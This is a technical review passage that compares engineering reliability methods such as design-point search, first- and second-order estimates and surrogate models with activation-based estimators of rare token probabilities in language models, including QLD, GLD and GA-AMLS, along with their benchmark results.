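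Another remedy is more like using activations. Wang and Li (2020), in *Semi-Supervised Deep Learning for High-Dimensional Uncertainty Quantification*, train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a narrow layer and then approximately reconstructs it. They include the computed value of g alongside the system's inputs so that failures and non-failures separate in the narrow layer. They then fit a Gaussian process to predict g from that layer's values, called latent variables. The autoencoder can't run on a new input because g is unknown, so they train a second network to predict the latent variables from the system's inputs alone.

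Their test function had 20 Gaussian inputs. With 150 evaluated samples and 1,000 unevaluated ones, they estimated a probability of 0.7898, close to the true value of 0.7880. But neither outcome is rare, and ordinary Kriging starts to struggle at about 20 inputs, so the result provides little evidence that the method can estimate probabilities of 10⁻⁵ in hundreds of dimensions.

Wang and Li's method also differs from activation-based estimation in what it approximates. They draw 100,000 samples from the original input distribution and map each one to the latent space, so their latent points come from real inputs and only the mapping and g are approximate. QLD and GA-AMLS keep g exact but approximate the distribution of the points. The success of latent spaces in engineering is therefore not evidence that approximating this distribution is safe.

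### What a surrogate would buy in a language model

There is little reason to use a surrogate model after the last layer. The limit state is an explicit formula, and most of the work in evaluating it is multiplying 512 numbers by a 512 × 48,262 matrix, which takes about 25 million multiplications. A Kriging model fitted to 500 points could predict the mean of g with roughly a hundredth as many, but it would replace an exact function with an approximation in far more dimensions than Kriging handles well. Wu and Hilton note that most of QLD's compute goes into the forward passes that produce the activations, and a surrogate for g would not reduce that compute.

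Speed matters more for GA-AMLS. Parulekar and Liu avoid backward passes through the full model by working from stored activations, but their sampler moves 2,000 artificial activations through 900 steps at every level, which takes 1.8 million evaluations of g per level for each target token. Comparing the target token with a shortlist of strong competitors, instead of the whole vocabulary, would still be a simpler shortcut than Kriging. Leaving out competitors can only lower g, so an activation that is safe against the shortlist is also safe against the full vocabulary. Only activations that appear to fail, or to reach the next level, would need the full calculation.

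After a middle layer, g takes more computation to evaluate and has no simple formula, which is the usual case for a surrogate. But with 17,408 inputs, the starting rule of (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 runs would require about 152 million evaluations, over 2,000 times the benchmark's budget. The remaining layers also take much less computation to run than a typical engineering simulation, and they are differentiable, so one backward pass gives the gradient of g with respect to all 17,408 inputs. A design-point search could therefore use the network itself instead of a surrogate.

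A surrogate after a middle layer would be attractive only if g were simple there, for instance nearly linear or dependent on a few directions. Nobody has measured this on the benchmark, but the two estimators that search over text provide some indirect evidence. ITGIS treats each token's effect on the target logit as separate and linear, while MHIS allows for interactions. ITGIS had the lower average loss on the 1-layer model (1.37 against 1.55), but MHIS did better on the 4-layer model (1.48 against 1.92). Wu and Hilton suspect that larger models are harder to approximate as linear functions and depend more on interactions between tokens. If so, a linear surrogate would work worst after an early layer of a deep network, where it would save the most computation.

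### A case where surrogates work

The slope study by Robjanghvad and Youwai is a favourable case. They described the soil with 200 independent standard Gaussian coefficients, 100 for its cohesion and 100 for its friction angle. Each coefficient multiplies a fixed spatial pattern, and the scaled patterns add up to a map of soil strength. The output is the factor of safety F, the factor by which one could divide the soil's strength before the slope collapsed, so the slope fails when F < 1. They computed F mainly with a neural network trained to satisfy the equations of equilibrium, and checked the results with the commercial finite-element program Abaqus. Their neural solver didn't directly provide the gradient that a design-point search needs, so they fitted surrogates.

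For a weak soil in which about 11% of slopes fail, they fitted three surrogates to the same 500 solver runs.

| Surrogate | β | First-order estimate of p | F at the design point, neural solver | F at the design point, Abaqus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.23 | 0.109 | 0.994 | 0.990 |
| Gaussian process | 1.24 | 0.107 | 1.004 | 0.983 |
| Eight neural networks, averaged | 1.13 | 0.130 | 1.014 | 0.998 |

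Each surrogate predicts F = 1 at its own design point by construction. The last two columns come from running the full solvers on those three soils, which were not in the surrogates' training data. Every point was within 2% of the limit state in both solvers. Plain sampling with 1,000 runs gave p = 0.113, close to all three estimates.

The surrogate has 200 inputs, well beyond the usual range of Kriging. It works because the logarithm of F is close to linear in the coefficients, so the more flexible surrogates were no more accurate than the linear one. Also, few directions matter, as the first five patterns account for 78% of the design point's squared length and the three design points lie in almost the same direction.

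The surrogates were less reliable for a stronger soil, where failure is rare. The linear surrogate behind the earlier estimate of 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ was fitted to data that included failures from importance sampling. When Robjanghvad and Youwai fitted a linear surrogate to the random soils alone, only one of which had failed, it gave 1.6 × 10⁻³, about 1.7 times the importance-sampling estimate. The problem would be worse for a surrogate after a middle layer, because 65,536 random inputs will usually contain no failures for the rarer target tokens. One could create failures by altering the activations and running the remaining layers, but these might not resemble failures caused by real text.

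Small errors in g also produce larger errors in tail probabilities. The study included a traditional method of slope analysis that needs much less computation than the full solvers. Its factors of safety had a correlation of 0.97 with the neural solver's and were typically about 3% higher, but for the stronger soil it gave a failure probability 8.3 times lower. A surrogate for a language model's margin could therefore seem very accurate on ordinary inputs and still badly misestimate the probability of a rare token.

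### The same check for an activation

Applied to a language model, the check in the slope study has an easy part and a hard part. The easy part is to insert the proposed design point into the network at the cut, run the remaining layers, and see whether the target token ties with its strongest competitor. This tests the surrogate if the point came from a surrogate after a middle layer, but it only repeats the original calculation if the point came from the exact limit state after the last layer.

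The harder part is showing that the design point describes something that can happen. In the slope study, any 200 coefficients translate directly into a cohesion and a friction angle for each of the mesh's 4,800 elements, so every design point is a soil that the full solvers can analyse. No comparable formula turns an activation into text. One would have to search for a token sequence that D allows and whose activation is close to the design point, then run the whole model on it to confirm that the target token gets the highest logit. If the search failed, one still wouldn't know whether such a sequence exists.

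Finding such a sequence would prove that the failure is possible, but not that activations like it occur as often as the fitted distribution predicts. Robjanghvad and Youwai, by contrast, know how likely each soil is under their model because they defined the coefficients as independent Gaussians.

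## Can a design point be found in activation space?

Wu and Hilton have already found design points in activation space, although they don't use the term. For each target token, they look for the shortest whitened activation that makes the model output that token, and they call this activation the shortest accepting vector. Under a Gaussian fit, this vector is the design point, and its length is the reliability index β.

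QLD uses only the vector's direction, to split each activation into two parts, and doesn't convert the vector's length into a probability. Taking that length as β would give the first-order estimate Φ(−β). Its accuracy would depend on the shape of the failure region and on the number of dimensions.

### The failure region after the final LayerNorm

Let wᵢ be the column of the unembedding matrix that belongs to token i. A whitened activation u corresponds to the post-LayerNorm activation v = Au + μ, so the target's logit is at least as high as competitor i's when

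(Au + μ)·(wₜ − wᵢ) ≥ 0.

With cᵢ = Aᵀ(wₜ − wᵢ) and bᵢ = μ·(wₜ − wᵢ), this becomes cᵢ·u + bᵢ ≥ 0, which describes a half-space. Here bᵢ is the target's lead over competitor i at the average activation. If bᵢ is negative, the boundary of the half-space lies at distance −bᵢ/‖cᵢ‖ from the origin.

With a vocabulary of |V| tokens, there are |V| − 1 = 48,261 such half-spaces, and the failure region is their intersection. This corresponds to a parallel system, which *High-Dimensional Stochastic Design Optimization by Adaptive-Sparse Polynomial Dimensional Decomposition* (2016) describes as failing only when several events occur together, whereas a series system fails when any one of them occurs.

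The region is convex because, if two activations put the target ahead of competitor i, so does every activation on the line segment between them. A convex region that excludes the origin has exactly one point nearest to the origin, because if two points tied, their midpoint would also be in the region and be nearer. A search for the design point therefore can't get stuck at a point that is only locally nearest.

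The region can also be convex before the final LayerNorm, even though the map to the logits isn't linear there. LayerNorm subtracts the average coordinate and divides by a positive number. If the network adds no constants afterwards, the division doesn't change which logit is higher, so each condition is still linear in the activation. Otherwise, the conditions also depend on the activation's length, and the region may not be convex.

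### Random constraint projection

Wu and Hilton find the vector with an algorithm they call random constraint projection. It starts from some point x and repeats two operations:

1. Pick at random one of the competitors that currently beat the target, and move x to the nearest point where the target draws level with it: x ← x − ((cᵢ·x + bᵢ)/‖cᵢ‖²)cᵢ.
2. If the target is now ahead of or level with every competitor, up to a small tolerance, multiply x by 0.99.

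After 200 steps, the algorithm stops shrinking x and returns the next point that lies in the failure region. This takes a trivial share of QLD's compute.

The projections alone would lead to some point in the region, and the shrinking draws that point towards the origin. Each operation projects x onto a convex set, either a half-space or a ball around the origin, and such a projection never moves x farther from any point in the set. The half-spaces all contain the design point. The ball also contains it as long as x is more than about 1% farther from the origin than the design point is, so no step can increase the distance from x to the design point while that condition holds.

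The result is only approximate. With a single competitor, each round would return x to the boundary and reduce its sideways distance from the design point by 1%, so 200 rounds would remove about 87% of that distance. In this case, a search that started at the origin would have no sideways distance to remove, but one that started 22.6 units to the side would still be about 3 units away after 200 rounds. For β = 5, it would return a vector of length 5.9.

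An error of that kind has little effect on QLD, which can work with any direction, but a large effect on a first-order estimate. A vector that is 1% too long lowers Φ(−β) by about 17% at β = 4.26 and 31% at β = 6. The algorithm returns points inside the failure region, to within the tolerance, so its errors always make the vector too long and the estimate too low. Minimising ‖u‖² under linear constraints is a standard quadratic programme, so a conventional solver would be a better choice and can find the minimum to any desired accuracy.

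### The first-order estimate is an upper bound

When the failure region F is convex, its probability under the Gaussian is at most Φ(−β). To prove this, let α = u*/β be the unit vector toward the design point. It is enough to show that α·u ≥ β for every u in F.

Suppose some v in F had α·v < β, and so u*·v < β². Since F is convex, it contains the points u* + s(v − u*) for all s between 0 and 1. Their squared length is

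β² + 2s(u*·v − β²) + s²‖v − u*‖².

The middle term is negative, and for small s it outweighs the last one. F would then contain a point nearer to the origin than u*, which contradicts the definition of the design point. So F lies in the half-space α·u ≥ β, which has Gaussian probability Φ(−β).

The bound can be loose. For example, suppose the target wins when u₁ ≥ 4 and u₂ ≥ 3. The nearest such point to the origin is (4, 3), so β = 5 and the first-order estimate is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The coordinates are independent, so the exact probability is Φ(−4)Φ(−3) = 4.3 × 10⁻⁸, 6.7 times lower. The estimate is too high because the plane touches the failure region only at its corner. One unit to the side of the design point, the distance needed along α rises from 5 to 5.75 on one side and 6.33 on the other.

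More competitors can widen the gap. Four perpendicular boundaries, each 2.5 from the origin, also give β = 5, but the exact probability is 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, about 190 times smaller than the estimate. Competitors can also lower the probability without moving the design point or changing β. Suppose ten extra competitors tie with the target at the design point, and their boundaries are perpendicular to one another and contain the direction α. Each one halves the exact probability, so together they reduce it by a factor of 1,024.

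The gap need not be enormous, even with 48,261 competing tokens. Tokens with similar unembedding columns produce nearly the same half-space, and at most 512 boundaries can be mutually perpendicular in 512 dimensions. The size of the gap for the benchmark's tokens has to be measured.

The usual correction for curvature doesn't help, because the boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at corners. But one can estimate the Gaussian probability by sampling, without running the model again. Each draw samples the 511 coordinates perpendicular to α from a standard Gaussian, which fixes a line parallel to α. The target wins on at most one interval [ℓ, r] of distances along that line, because the failure region is convex. The estimate is the average of Φ(r) − Φ(ℓ) over many draws.

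### The bound for real activations

The proof that F lies beyond the plane uses only geometry, so it also holds for real activations. Whatever their distribution, the target can win only if α·u ≥ β, so the true probability p is at most the probability that α·u reaches β. The Gaussian assumption is used only to calculate that upper bound.

The low tail probability comes mostly from assuming that the projection is Gaussian. If only its mean of 0 and variance of 1 are known, Cantelli's inequality, a general bound on tail probabilities, gives at most 1/(1 + β²), which is 3.8% for β = 5. The Gaussian assumption reduces this to 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. A Student-t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, scaled to variance 1, gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, about 400 times the Gaussian value.

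In a doctoral thesis on rare failures in high dimensions, Chiron (2023) describes a version of the first-order method for elliptical distributions, which include the Student-t. In standardised coordinates, the density of these distributions depends only on the distance from the origin and decreases with it, so a heavier-tailed fit leaves the design point and the search for it unchanged. It changes only the failure probability, which is calculated with the cumulative distribution function of a single coordinate instead of Φ.

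For real inputs, corners in the failure region can make Φ(−β) too high, and heavy tails along α can make it too low. These errors could partly cancel, so close agreement with the benchmark's reference values wouldn't show that the Gaussian describes the tail well.

### Typical failures are far from the design point

For the benchmark's probabilities, β lies between about 4.3 and 6.0, but a typical whitened activation has length √512 ≈ 22.6. The chance that a 512-dimensional standard Gaussian vector is shorter than 6 is less than 10⁻¹⁹³, so vectors this short can't contribute noticeably to the probability of an event as rare as 10⁻⁹.

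If the boundary is flat and β = 5, the vectors beyond it have an average coordinate along α of φ(5)/Φ(−5) ≈ 5.19, where φ is the standard Gaussian density. Their other 511 coordinates vary as they do for any other vector, so a typical failing vector has a length of about 23.2, hardly more than that of vectors in general. The design point has a coordinate of 5 along α and zero in the other 511 directions, so it makes an angle of about 77° with a typical failing vector. For post-LayerNorm activations, this also means that the design point generally lies off the sphere that contains the network's real outputs.

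In *Beyond the Design Point*, Broccardo and Royset (2026) make the related objection that the design point shows where failure begins but not what a failure is like. They propose a mean failure point, which for a flat boundary lies in the same direction at distance φ(β)/Φ(−β) from the origin. In 512 dimensions, this point is still not a typical failure, because averaging cancels the random variation in the other 511 coordinates.

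In *Geometric insight into the challenges of solving high-dimensional reliability problems*, Katafygiotis and Zuev (2008) used the term "important ring" for the thin shell that contains nearly all the probability. As Chiron summarises their argument, design points typically lie outside this ring, so the regions around them contribute almost nothing to the failure probability. *Implications of high-dimensional geometry for structural reliability analysis* adds that most samples also lie in an equatorial slab, meaning that their component along a given direction is small compared with their length.

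None of this harms the first-order estimate if the boundary is flat, because the probability then depends on one coordinate only. The trouble is that the boundary has to stay flat out to a distance of 22.6, where the failures are. Suppose it bends away from the origin slightly, so that failure requires

u₁ ≥ 5 + 0.005(u₂² + … + u₅₁₂²).

The design point is still at distance 5, and the boundary there curves like a sphere of radius 100, which would look flat in any plot of the neighbourhood. But the sum in brackets is usually close to 511, so a typical vector fails only if u₁ reaches about 7.6. The exact probability is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, roughly 7 million times smaller than Φ(−5). If the boundary curved towards the origin by the same amount, the probability would be about 0.8%, roughly 28,000 times larger than Φ(−5).

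The second-order reliability method is meant to correct for such bending. Breitung's version, which Chiron gives, multiplies Φ(−β) by a factor (1 + βκ)^(−1/2) for each principal curvature κ of the boundary at the design point. Here all 511 curvatures equal 0.01, and the correction lowers the estimate by a factor of 260,000. This is far short of the 7 million needed, because the formula is accurate only when β is large and the number of dimensions stays fixed.

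Chiron cites *The role of the design point for calculating failure probabilities* (Valdebenito, Pradlwarter and Schuëller, 2010) for an engineering example in which the first-order method is inaccurate in high dimensions. According to the abstract of *Implications of high-dimensional geometry*, the method may still work well in many such problems, but its result doesn't show how accurate it is. For post-LayerNorm activations, however, convexity fixes the sign of the error under the Gaussian, and the sampling calculation above can estimate its size.

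The direction of the design point remains useful in 512 dimensions. If the boundary is close to flat, α is the only direction in which failing vectors differ from the others. Wu and Hilton tried at least two alternatives. One was the target's column of the unembedding matrix, mapped to whitened space, which raises the target's logit but ignores its competitors. The other was the mean of a standard Gaussian vector conditioned on lying in the failure region. With many competitors, this mean can point in a different direction from the design point, and in the example with ten extra competitors and β = 5, the angle between them is 26°. Wu and Hilton chose the design point after initial experiments.

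### Searching at an earlier layer

After a middle layer, the failure region isn't an intersection of half-spaces in the activation, so random constraint projection no longer applies. The standard design-point search for a general limit state is the Hasofer–Lind–Rackwitz–Fiessler (HLRF) iteration. Let G be the limit-state function in whitened coordinates. The linear approximation to G at the current point uₖ equals zero on a plane perpendicular to the gradient, and the next point is the point of that plane nearest the origin:

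uₖ₊₁ = [(∇G(uₖ)·uₖ − G(uₖ)) / ‖∇G(uₖ)‖²] ∇G(uₖ).

If the sequence converges, it converges to a point u* where G(u*) = 0 and the vector u* points directly opposite the gradient. Bourinet (2015) writes these conditions as α = −∇G(u*)/‖∇G(u*)‖ and β = α·u*. A design point must satisfy them, but other points on the boundary can too. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the remaining layers. Chiron reports that the first-order method usually takes under a hundred evaluations, which is negligible compared with the benchmark's 65,536 model calls.

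The iteration can fail to converge, though, even on the two-competitor example, where the limit-state function is the larger of 4 − u₁ and 3 − u₂. From the origin, the iteration follows the first expression and moves to (4, 0). The second expression is larger there, so the next step leads to (0, 3), where the first is larger again. The iteration then alternates between these two points and never reaches the design point at (4, 3), because each step uses only the strongest competitor's expression and does not keep the other's at zero.

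*Limit-behavior of a hybrid evolutionary algorithm for the Hasofer-Lind reliability index problem* (das Neves Carneiro and Conceição António, 2023) notes that gradient-based searches often diverge in high dimensions, or when the limit state is highly concave or not smooth. A language model's margin is not smooth, because it has a kink wherever the strongest competitor changes. One remedy is to linearise the margins over all the strong competitors together, find the nearest point that satisfies every linear condition, and repeat. On the two-competitor example, this method reaches (4, 3) in one step.

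Even if the search succeeded, curvature would still be a problem, and it is a worse one in the middle of the network. An input of 34 tokens has 17,408 dimensions there, and a typical whitened vector has length 132. A curvature of 0.0003 in every sideways direction, equivalent to a sphere of radius 3,400, would be enough to move the boundary by the same 2.6 units as in the earlier example. A design-point search examines the boundary only near one point, where such slight curvature would be very hard to detect.

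A non-convex failure region can also have several locally nearest points. This is plausible for text because quite different phrases may lead a model to the same token. Two equally distant regions would at most double the failure probability, but a thousand could multiply it by up to a thousand. Chiron describes a procedure by Der Kiureghian and Dakessian that looks for these points one at a time. After finding a design point, it adds a smooth bulge to the limit-state function around that point, so that the neighbourhood counts as safe, and searches again from the opposite side of the origin. It stops when the search returns a point that the bulges created.

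The procedure finds all four failure regions in Chiron's two-dimensional example. Activation space has thousands of dimensions and possibly many more failure regions, so reaching the stopping point there is much weaker evidence that the procedure has found them all. This problem doesn't arise after the final LayerNorm, because all the activations that produce the target lie in one convex region, whatever kind of text they came from.

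### Image classifiers

Researchers have run design-point searches on neural networks whose inputs are already continuous. One example is estimating how often a classifier mislabels an image after independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel. Dividing the noise by σ gives standard normal space exactly. If the smallest change that causes an error has length r, then β = r/σ. Adversarial attacks, which machine-learning researchers developed for other reasons, search for small changes that cause errors, so they can also serve as design-point searches.

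Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, use adversarial attacks to direct importance sampling and compare the results with first- and second-order reliability methods. They report accurate estimates for various models on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs), but acknowledge that the method depends on how well the attack works and can't handle very high-dimensional data, such as the larger photographs in ImageNet. In the doctoral thesis *Reliability of Deep Learning with rare event simulation* (2024), Tit also stresses that traditional reliability methods are hard to apply to high-dimensional data. *Statistical Reliability ML*, a software package from the technology company Thales, also offers the first-order method for networks with noisy inputs and can use adversarial attacks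 to find the design point.

Bai, Huang and colleagues deal with failure regions with more than one important point. They use mixed integer programming, an exact optimisation method, to find a network's dominating points. For Gaussian inputs, these are points whose half-spaces together cover the failure region. Summing Φ(−β) over these points gives an upper bound on the region's Gaussian probability, which extends the bound for convex regions to non-convex ones.

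An MNIST image has 784 pixels, more than the 512 dimensions at the end of the benchmark's models, so dimension count alone shouldn't rule out a design-point search in activation space. The larger difference is that in the image problem, as in the slope study, the analyst chose the Gaussian and every point is a valid input.

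## What happens when parts of different activations are recombined as if independent?

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), Wu and Hilton's main activation-based estimator, cuts each real activation into two parts and joins parts from different inputs, whereas a Gaussian fit replaces the real activations with a formula. Recombining the parts turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, as many as the inputs used to estimate the benchmark's reference probabilities. The artificial activations have the same distribution as the real ones only if the two parts are independent.

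The method grew out of a Gaussian model. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton recalls that a Gaussian fitted to the logits missed the tails, and that the useful part of the model turned out to be the split into two pieces.

### The procedure

For a target token, QLD works as follows:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and whiten the post-LayerNorm activations, which gives vectors u₁, …, uₙ.
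2. Choose a unit vector α in whitened space. Wu and Hilton use the direction of the design point.
3. Split each vector into its coordinate along α, sᵢ = α·uᵢ, and the remainder rᵢ = uᵢ − sᵢα, which varies in the other 511 dimensions.
4. Pair every coordinate with every remainder, and check for each of the n² vectors sᵢα + rⱼ whether the target token has the highest logit.
5. Divide the number of pairs that pass the check by n².

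Every coordinate and every remainder in the fitted activation distribution comes from an actual input, so the method makes no assumption about the shape of either part's distribution. It also doesn't extrapolate along α, because no artificial activation lies farther in that direction than the farthest real one. In *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, an undergraduate thesis that expands on the paper, Wu (2025) reports modeling one of the parts with a Gaussian. That variant can return a positive estimate even when all n² pairs are far from the failure region, but it performed worse than plain QLD.

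Checking 4.3 billion pairs one at a time would be very slow, but the shape of the failure region makes it unnecessary. In the notation of the design-point calculation, the target is level with or ahead of competitor k when cₖ·u + bₖ ≥ 0. For a fixed remainder rⱼ, this becomes a condition on a single number s:

s(cₖ·α) ≥ −(bₖ + cₖ·rⱼ).

If cₖ·α is positive, the condition sets a lower limit on s, and if it is negative, an upper limit. If it is zero, s makes no difference to that competitor. The target wins when s lies between the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. The method sorts the n coordinates once, then finds each end of this interval in the sorted list with a binary search of about 16 comparisons, which gives the number of coordinates inside the interval. Adding these numbers over all the remainders gives the exact count, and the work grows roughly in proportion to n instead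 of n². Parulekar and Liu measured about 1.3 seconds per target token for QLD, excluding the forward passes it shares between tokens, compared with 72 seconds for ITGIS and 132 for MHIS.

As Wu notes, cutting each activation into k parts instead of two would give nᵏ artificial activations, but the sorting trick relies on a split into one dimension and all the rest. Each extra part would also have to be independent of the others.

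### How many samples does the recombination save?

Wu and Hilton illustrate the possible gain with a two-dimensional example, in which the remainder r is also a single number and the two parts are independent standard Gaussians. Recombining them therefore causes no bias, and the relevant measure is the number of samples needed to get a positive estimate reliably. They compare three events with the same probability, p = Φ(−10). The last column applies the same rates to a probability of 10⁻⁹.

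| The target token wins when | Samples needed, roughly | At p = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| s > 10 | p^(−1) | 1,000,000,000 |
| s + r > 10√2 | p^(−1/2) | 32,000 |
| s + 2r > 10√5 | p^(−5/9) | 100,000 |

When only s matters, attaching different remainders to the same coordinates gives no new values of s, so QLD needs as many samples as plain sampling. In the other two cases, QLD can pair the largest s with the largest r, even though they come from different inputs. The largest of n Gaussian values is about m = √(2 ln n). For s + r > 10√2, both values must reach m = 10/√2, which takes about e²⁵ samples. This is p^(−1/2), because p is about e⁻⁵⁰, ignoring smaller factors. For s + 2r > 10√5, the same argument gives m = 10√5/3, which takes about p^(−5/9) samples. At p = 10⁻⁹, a budget of 65,536 samples is therefore enough for s + r but not for s + 2r.

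The n² artificial activations also contain much less information than n² real ones would. In the earlier example, the target wins when u₁ ≥ 4 and u₂ ≥ 3, which has a Gaussian probability of 4.3 × 10⁻⁸. If the activations are split along the first axis, a sample of 65,536 contains on average about two values of u₁ above 4 and 88 values of u₂ above 3, which make 184 successful pairs. If these pairs were independent, the relative error would be 7%. It is actually about 70%, because the pairs reuse the same few values of u₁. Roughly one sample in eight contains no value of u₁ above 4 and gives an estimate of zero.

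The design point's direction is an odd choice by this standard. The whole failure region lies beyond the plane α·u = β, and an artificial activation's coordinate along α is sᵢ, so it can fail only if sᵢ ≥ β. In the example, β = 5, and 98% of samples of this size would contain no such coordinate. If only one competitor mattered, the failure region would be a half-space and QLD would gain nothing over plain sampling, as in the table's first row. QLD gains only when other competitors exclude most of the half-space from the failure region, so that a suitable remainder is also rare. For p = 10⁻⁷, splitting the rarity evenly between the coordinate and the remainder would need β ≈ 3.4 under the Gaussian.

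Wu and Hilton's reason for the choice is that the remainder has 511 dimensions and s has one, so along most directions s would have almost no influence on the output. In practice the choice seems to work better than the half-space case suggests, since Parulekar and Liu find that QLD avoids the frequent zeros of the text-based estimators. Either many of the benchmark's design points are much closer to the origin than p = Φ(−β) would imply, or the activations have heavy tails along α. (The search for α is approximate, so the limit on sᵢ is too.)

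### Uncorrelated parts can still be dependent

Whitening makes s uncorrelated with the remainder, but not necessarily independent of it. To see how large an error this can cause in the estimate, suppose s is usually zero, but is large and positive on one input in 2,000 and equally large and negative on another one in 2,000. Suppose one coordinate of the remainder behaves the same way, and the model outputs the target token only if both are large and positive.

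| How the large values occur | True probability | QLD's estimate with unlimited samples |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Only within the same 1% of inputs, and independently there | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Never on the same input | 0 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

The correlation is zero in every row, either because the two signs are equally likely to agree or disagree, or because one of the values is always zero. The estimate is the same in every row because QLD uses only the separate distribution of each part. It is correct in the first row, 100 times too low in the second, and positive in the third, where the event is impossible.

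Something like the third case could happen if one kind of text moves the activation towards the target token and a different kind suppresses the target's competitors. QLD would combine part of one activation with part of the other, even though there may be no input that has both effects. This can happen even when the benchmark's tokens are independent, because both parts of an activation depend on the same tokens.

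With real text, the inputs can also be a source of dependence. *Low Probability Estimation*, a LessWrong post by a former ARC researcher, describes a hypothetical model that misbehaves only on prompts that are extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. If each property occurs in 2 of every 10,000 prompts and the three are independent, the probability of all three together is 8 × 10⁻¹². But the properties could easily be correlated in either direction, and the post argues that such a correlation is a fact about the prompts that occur in the world and can't be found by examining the model.

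Parulekar and Liu find that QLD's raw estimates on the benchmark are generally too high, most of all for the rarest tokens. They suspect the cause is heavy tails that remain after whitening. A heavy tail shared by both parts can lower the estimate, as in the table's second row, or raise it. If the inputs with a very large s also have unusually large remainders, the competitors' logits vary widely on those inputs and often exceed the target's. QLD pairs the same large s with ordinary remainders, so the target has the highest logit too often.

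Selection may also explain some of the pattern. Tokens whose true probability is lower than independence predicts are more likely to be among the rarest, so even if an estimator erred equally often in both directions, its estimates would look too high for those tokens.

### The Gaussian baseline

Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), the baseline that uses only the margin, doesn't recombine anything. If the target logit minus the highest logit were Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the estimate would be Φ(μ/σ), with μ negative. Wu and Hilton instead use

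exp(−(aμ/(σ + ε))² + b) + c,

and fit the constants a, b, c and ε to the true probabilities, separately for each distribution. With a = 1/√2 and ε = 0, the exponential falls off like the Gaussian density, which is close to the tail probability apart from a slowly changing factor. A smaller a gives a heavier tail, so the baseline can correct for tails that are uniformly heavier than Gaussian. It can't correct for differences in tail shape between tokens, because its estimate depends on little besides μ/σ.

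### What the score measures

The Itakura–Saito loss is a proper scoring rule, so someone unsure of the true probability minimises their expected loss by reporting its mean. For the same reason, the benchmark's crudest baseline, which gives every token the same estimate, does best when that estimate is the average of the true probabilities. Its loss is then the logarithm of that average minus the average of the probabilities' logarithms. For token probabilities spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, this is 2.4. The baseline's actual losses range from 1.9 to 3.0, depending on the model and distribution.

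Before scoring, Wu and Hilton apply a fitted curve, axᶜ + b, to the estimates. The b term makes estimates of zero positive, a removes any constant factor, and c stretches or compresses the logarithmic scale. An estimator that was always exactly 100 times too high would therefore get a perfect score, as would one whose overestimate grew with rarity according to a power law. The published losses measure how consistently an estimator orders and spaces the tokens, and they leave out much of the overestimation that Parulekar and Liu see in the raw output.

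The fit also limits how badly a method can score. Setting a or c to zero turns any estimator into a constant, so a useless estimator scores about the same as the constant baseline. It can score slightly worse because Wu and Hilton fit the curve without the token they are scoring. For example, GLD's loss for the english distribution on the 4-layer model is 2.74, compared with 2.70 for the constant.

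### The original results

These are Wu and Hilton's average losses over the eight distributions, where lower is better. MHIS and ITGIS are the two importance-sampling estimators that search over text.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

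QLD does better than the constant on all three models, so recombined activations contain information about events too rare to appear in the sample. But it does worse than both text-based methods on every model, and its advantage over the constant shrinks from 0.80 on the 1-layer model to 0.46 on the 4-layer model. None of the methods is accurate in absolute terms. An estimator would have a loss of 1.48 if every estimate were 11 times too high or 3.8 times too low, and a loss of 2.16 if every estimate were about 23 times too high or 4.7 times too low. Wu and Hilton also scored the methods by squared error in the logarithm of the probability, with a new fit, and found qualitatively the same results.

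Results differed widely between distributions, which the averages don't show. On the 4-layer model, QLD's loss was 1.57 for english and 1.77 for spanish, well below the constant's 2.70 and 2.64. For hex and camel it was 2.43 and 2.45, almost the same as the constant's 2.48 and 2.49. QLD was the best method in only one of the 24 combinations of model and distribution (spanish on the 1-layer model).

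*Low Probability Estimation* calls this a negative result for ARC's methods, and Hilton says the text-based methods are currently ahead. ARC is interested in activation-based estimation because of cases where no search could find a failing input. Its example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function. Finding an input with a particular hash is infeasible, but treating the output as random immediately gives the probability of that hash. The benchmark doesn't test such cases, because its text-based methods can often find failing inputs.

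### Why more samples don't fix it

QLD could be inaccurate because 65,536 samples are too few, or because the two parts of an activation are dependent. More data would fix only the first problem. When Wu and Hilton ran QLD with many more samples, its accuracy improved but levelled off below that of the importance-sampling methods. An uneven split between s and the remainder can't explain this, since its effect should vanish as the sample grows, so they attribute the remaining error to the independence assumption. The fitted curve had already removed any error common to all the tokens, so the remaining error must vary from token to token.

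Repeated runs seem to support this. Parulekar and Liu ran QLD five times on each of 264 targets. The typical spread between runs was at most 0.04 in the base-10 logarithm, or about 10%, while the errors of different tokens had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.8, or a factor of 4 to 63. But this is weaker evidence than the plateau. If the five runs shared one set of stored activations, only the search for α would vary between them, and the small spread would not rule out sampling error.

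The published losses also understate QLD's performance somewhat. Parulekar and Liu found a bug in the public code's search for the design point. The search should accept a target logit that trails a competitor's by up to a small tolerance, but the code required the target to lead by at least that tolerance. A point that the search had just moved onto a boundary, where the two logits are equal, therefore still counted as a violation. Wu had mentioned minor bugs in the tolerance and did not expect them to affect the results, but Parulekar and Liu report that their correction improved QLD's performance. The bug affected only the choice of the direction α, and QLD treats the two parts as independent whichever direction it uses. The overestimates that Parulekar and Liu describe come from the corrected code.

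## How accurate is multilevel splitting in activation space?

QLD is inaccurate mainly because it treats two parts of an activation as independent. Parulekar and Liu's estimator, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), fits a heavy-tailed distribution to real activations instead of recombining them. It then samples further into the tail in stages, using a method that engineers developed for very rare failures.

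### Multilevel splitting

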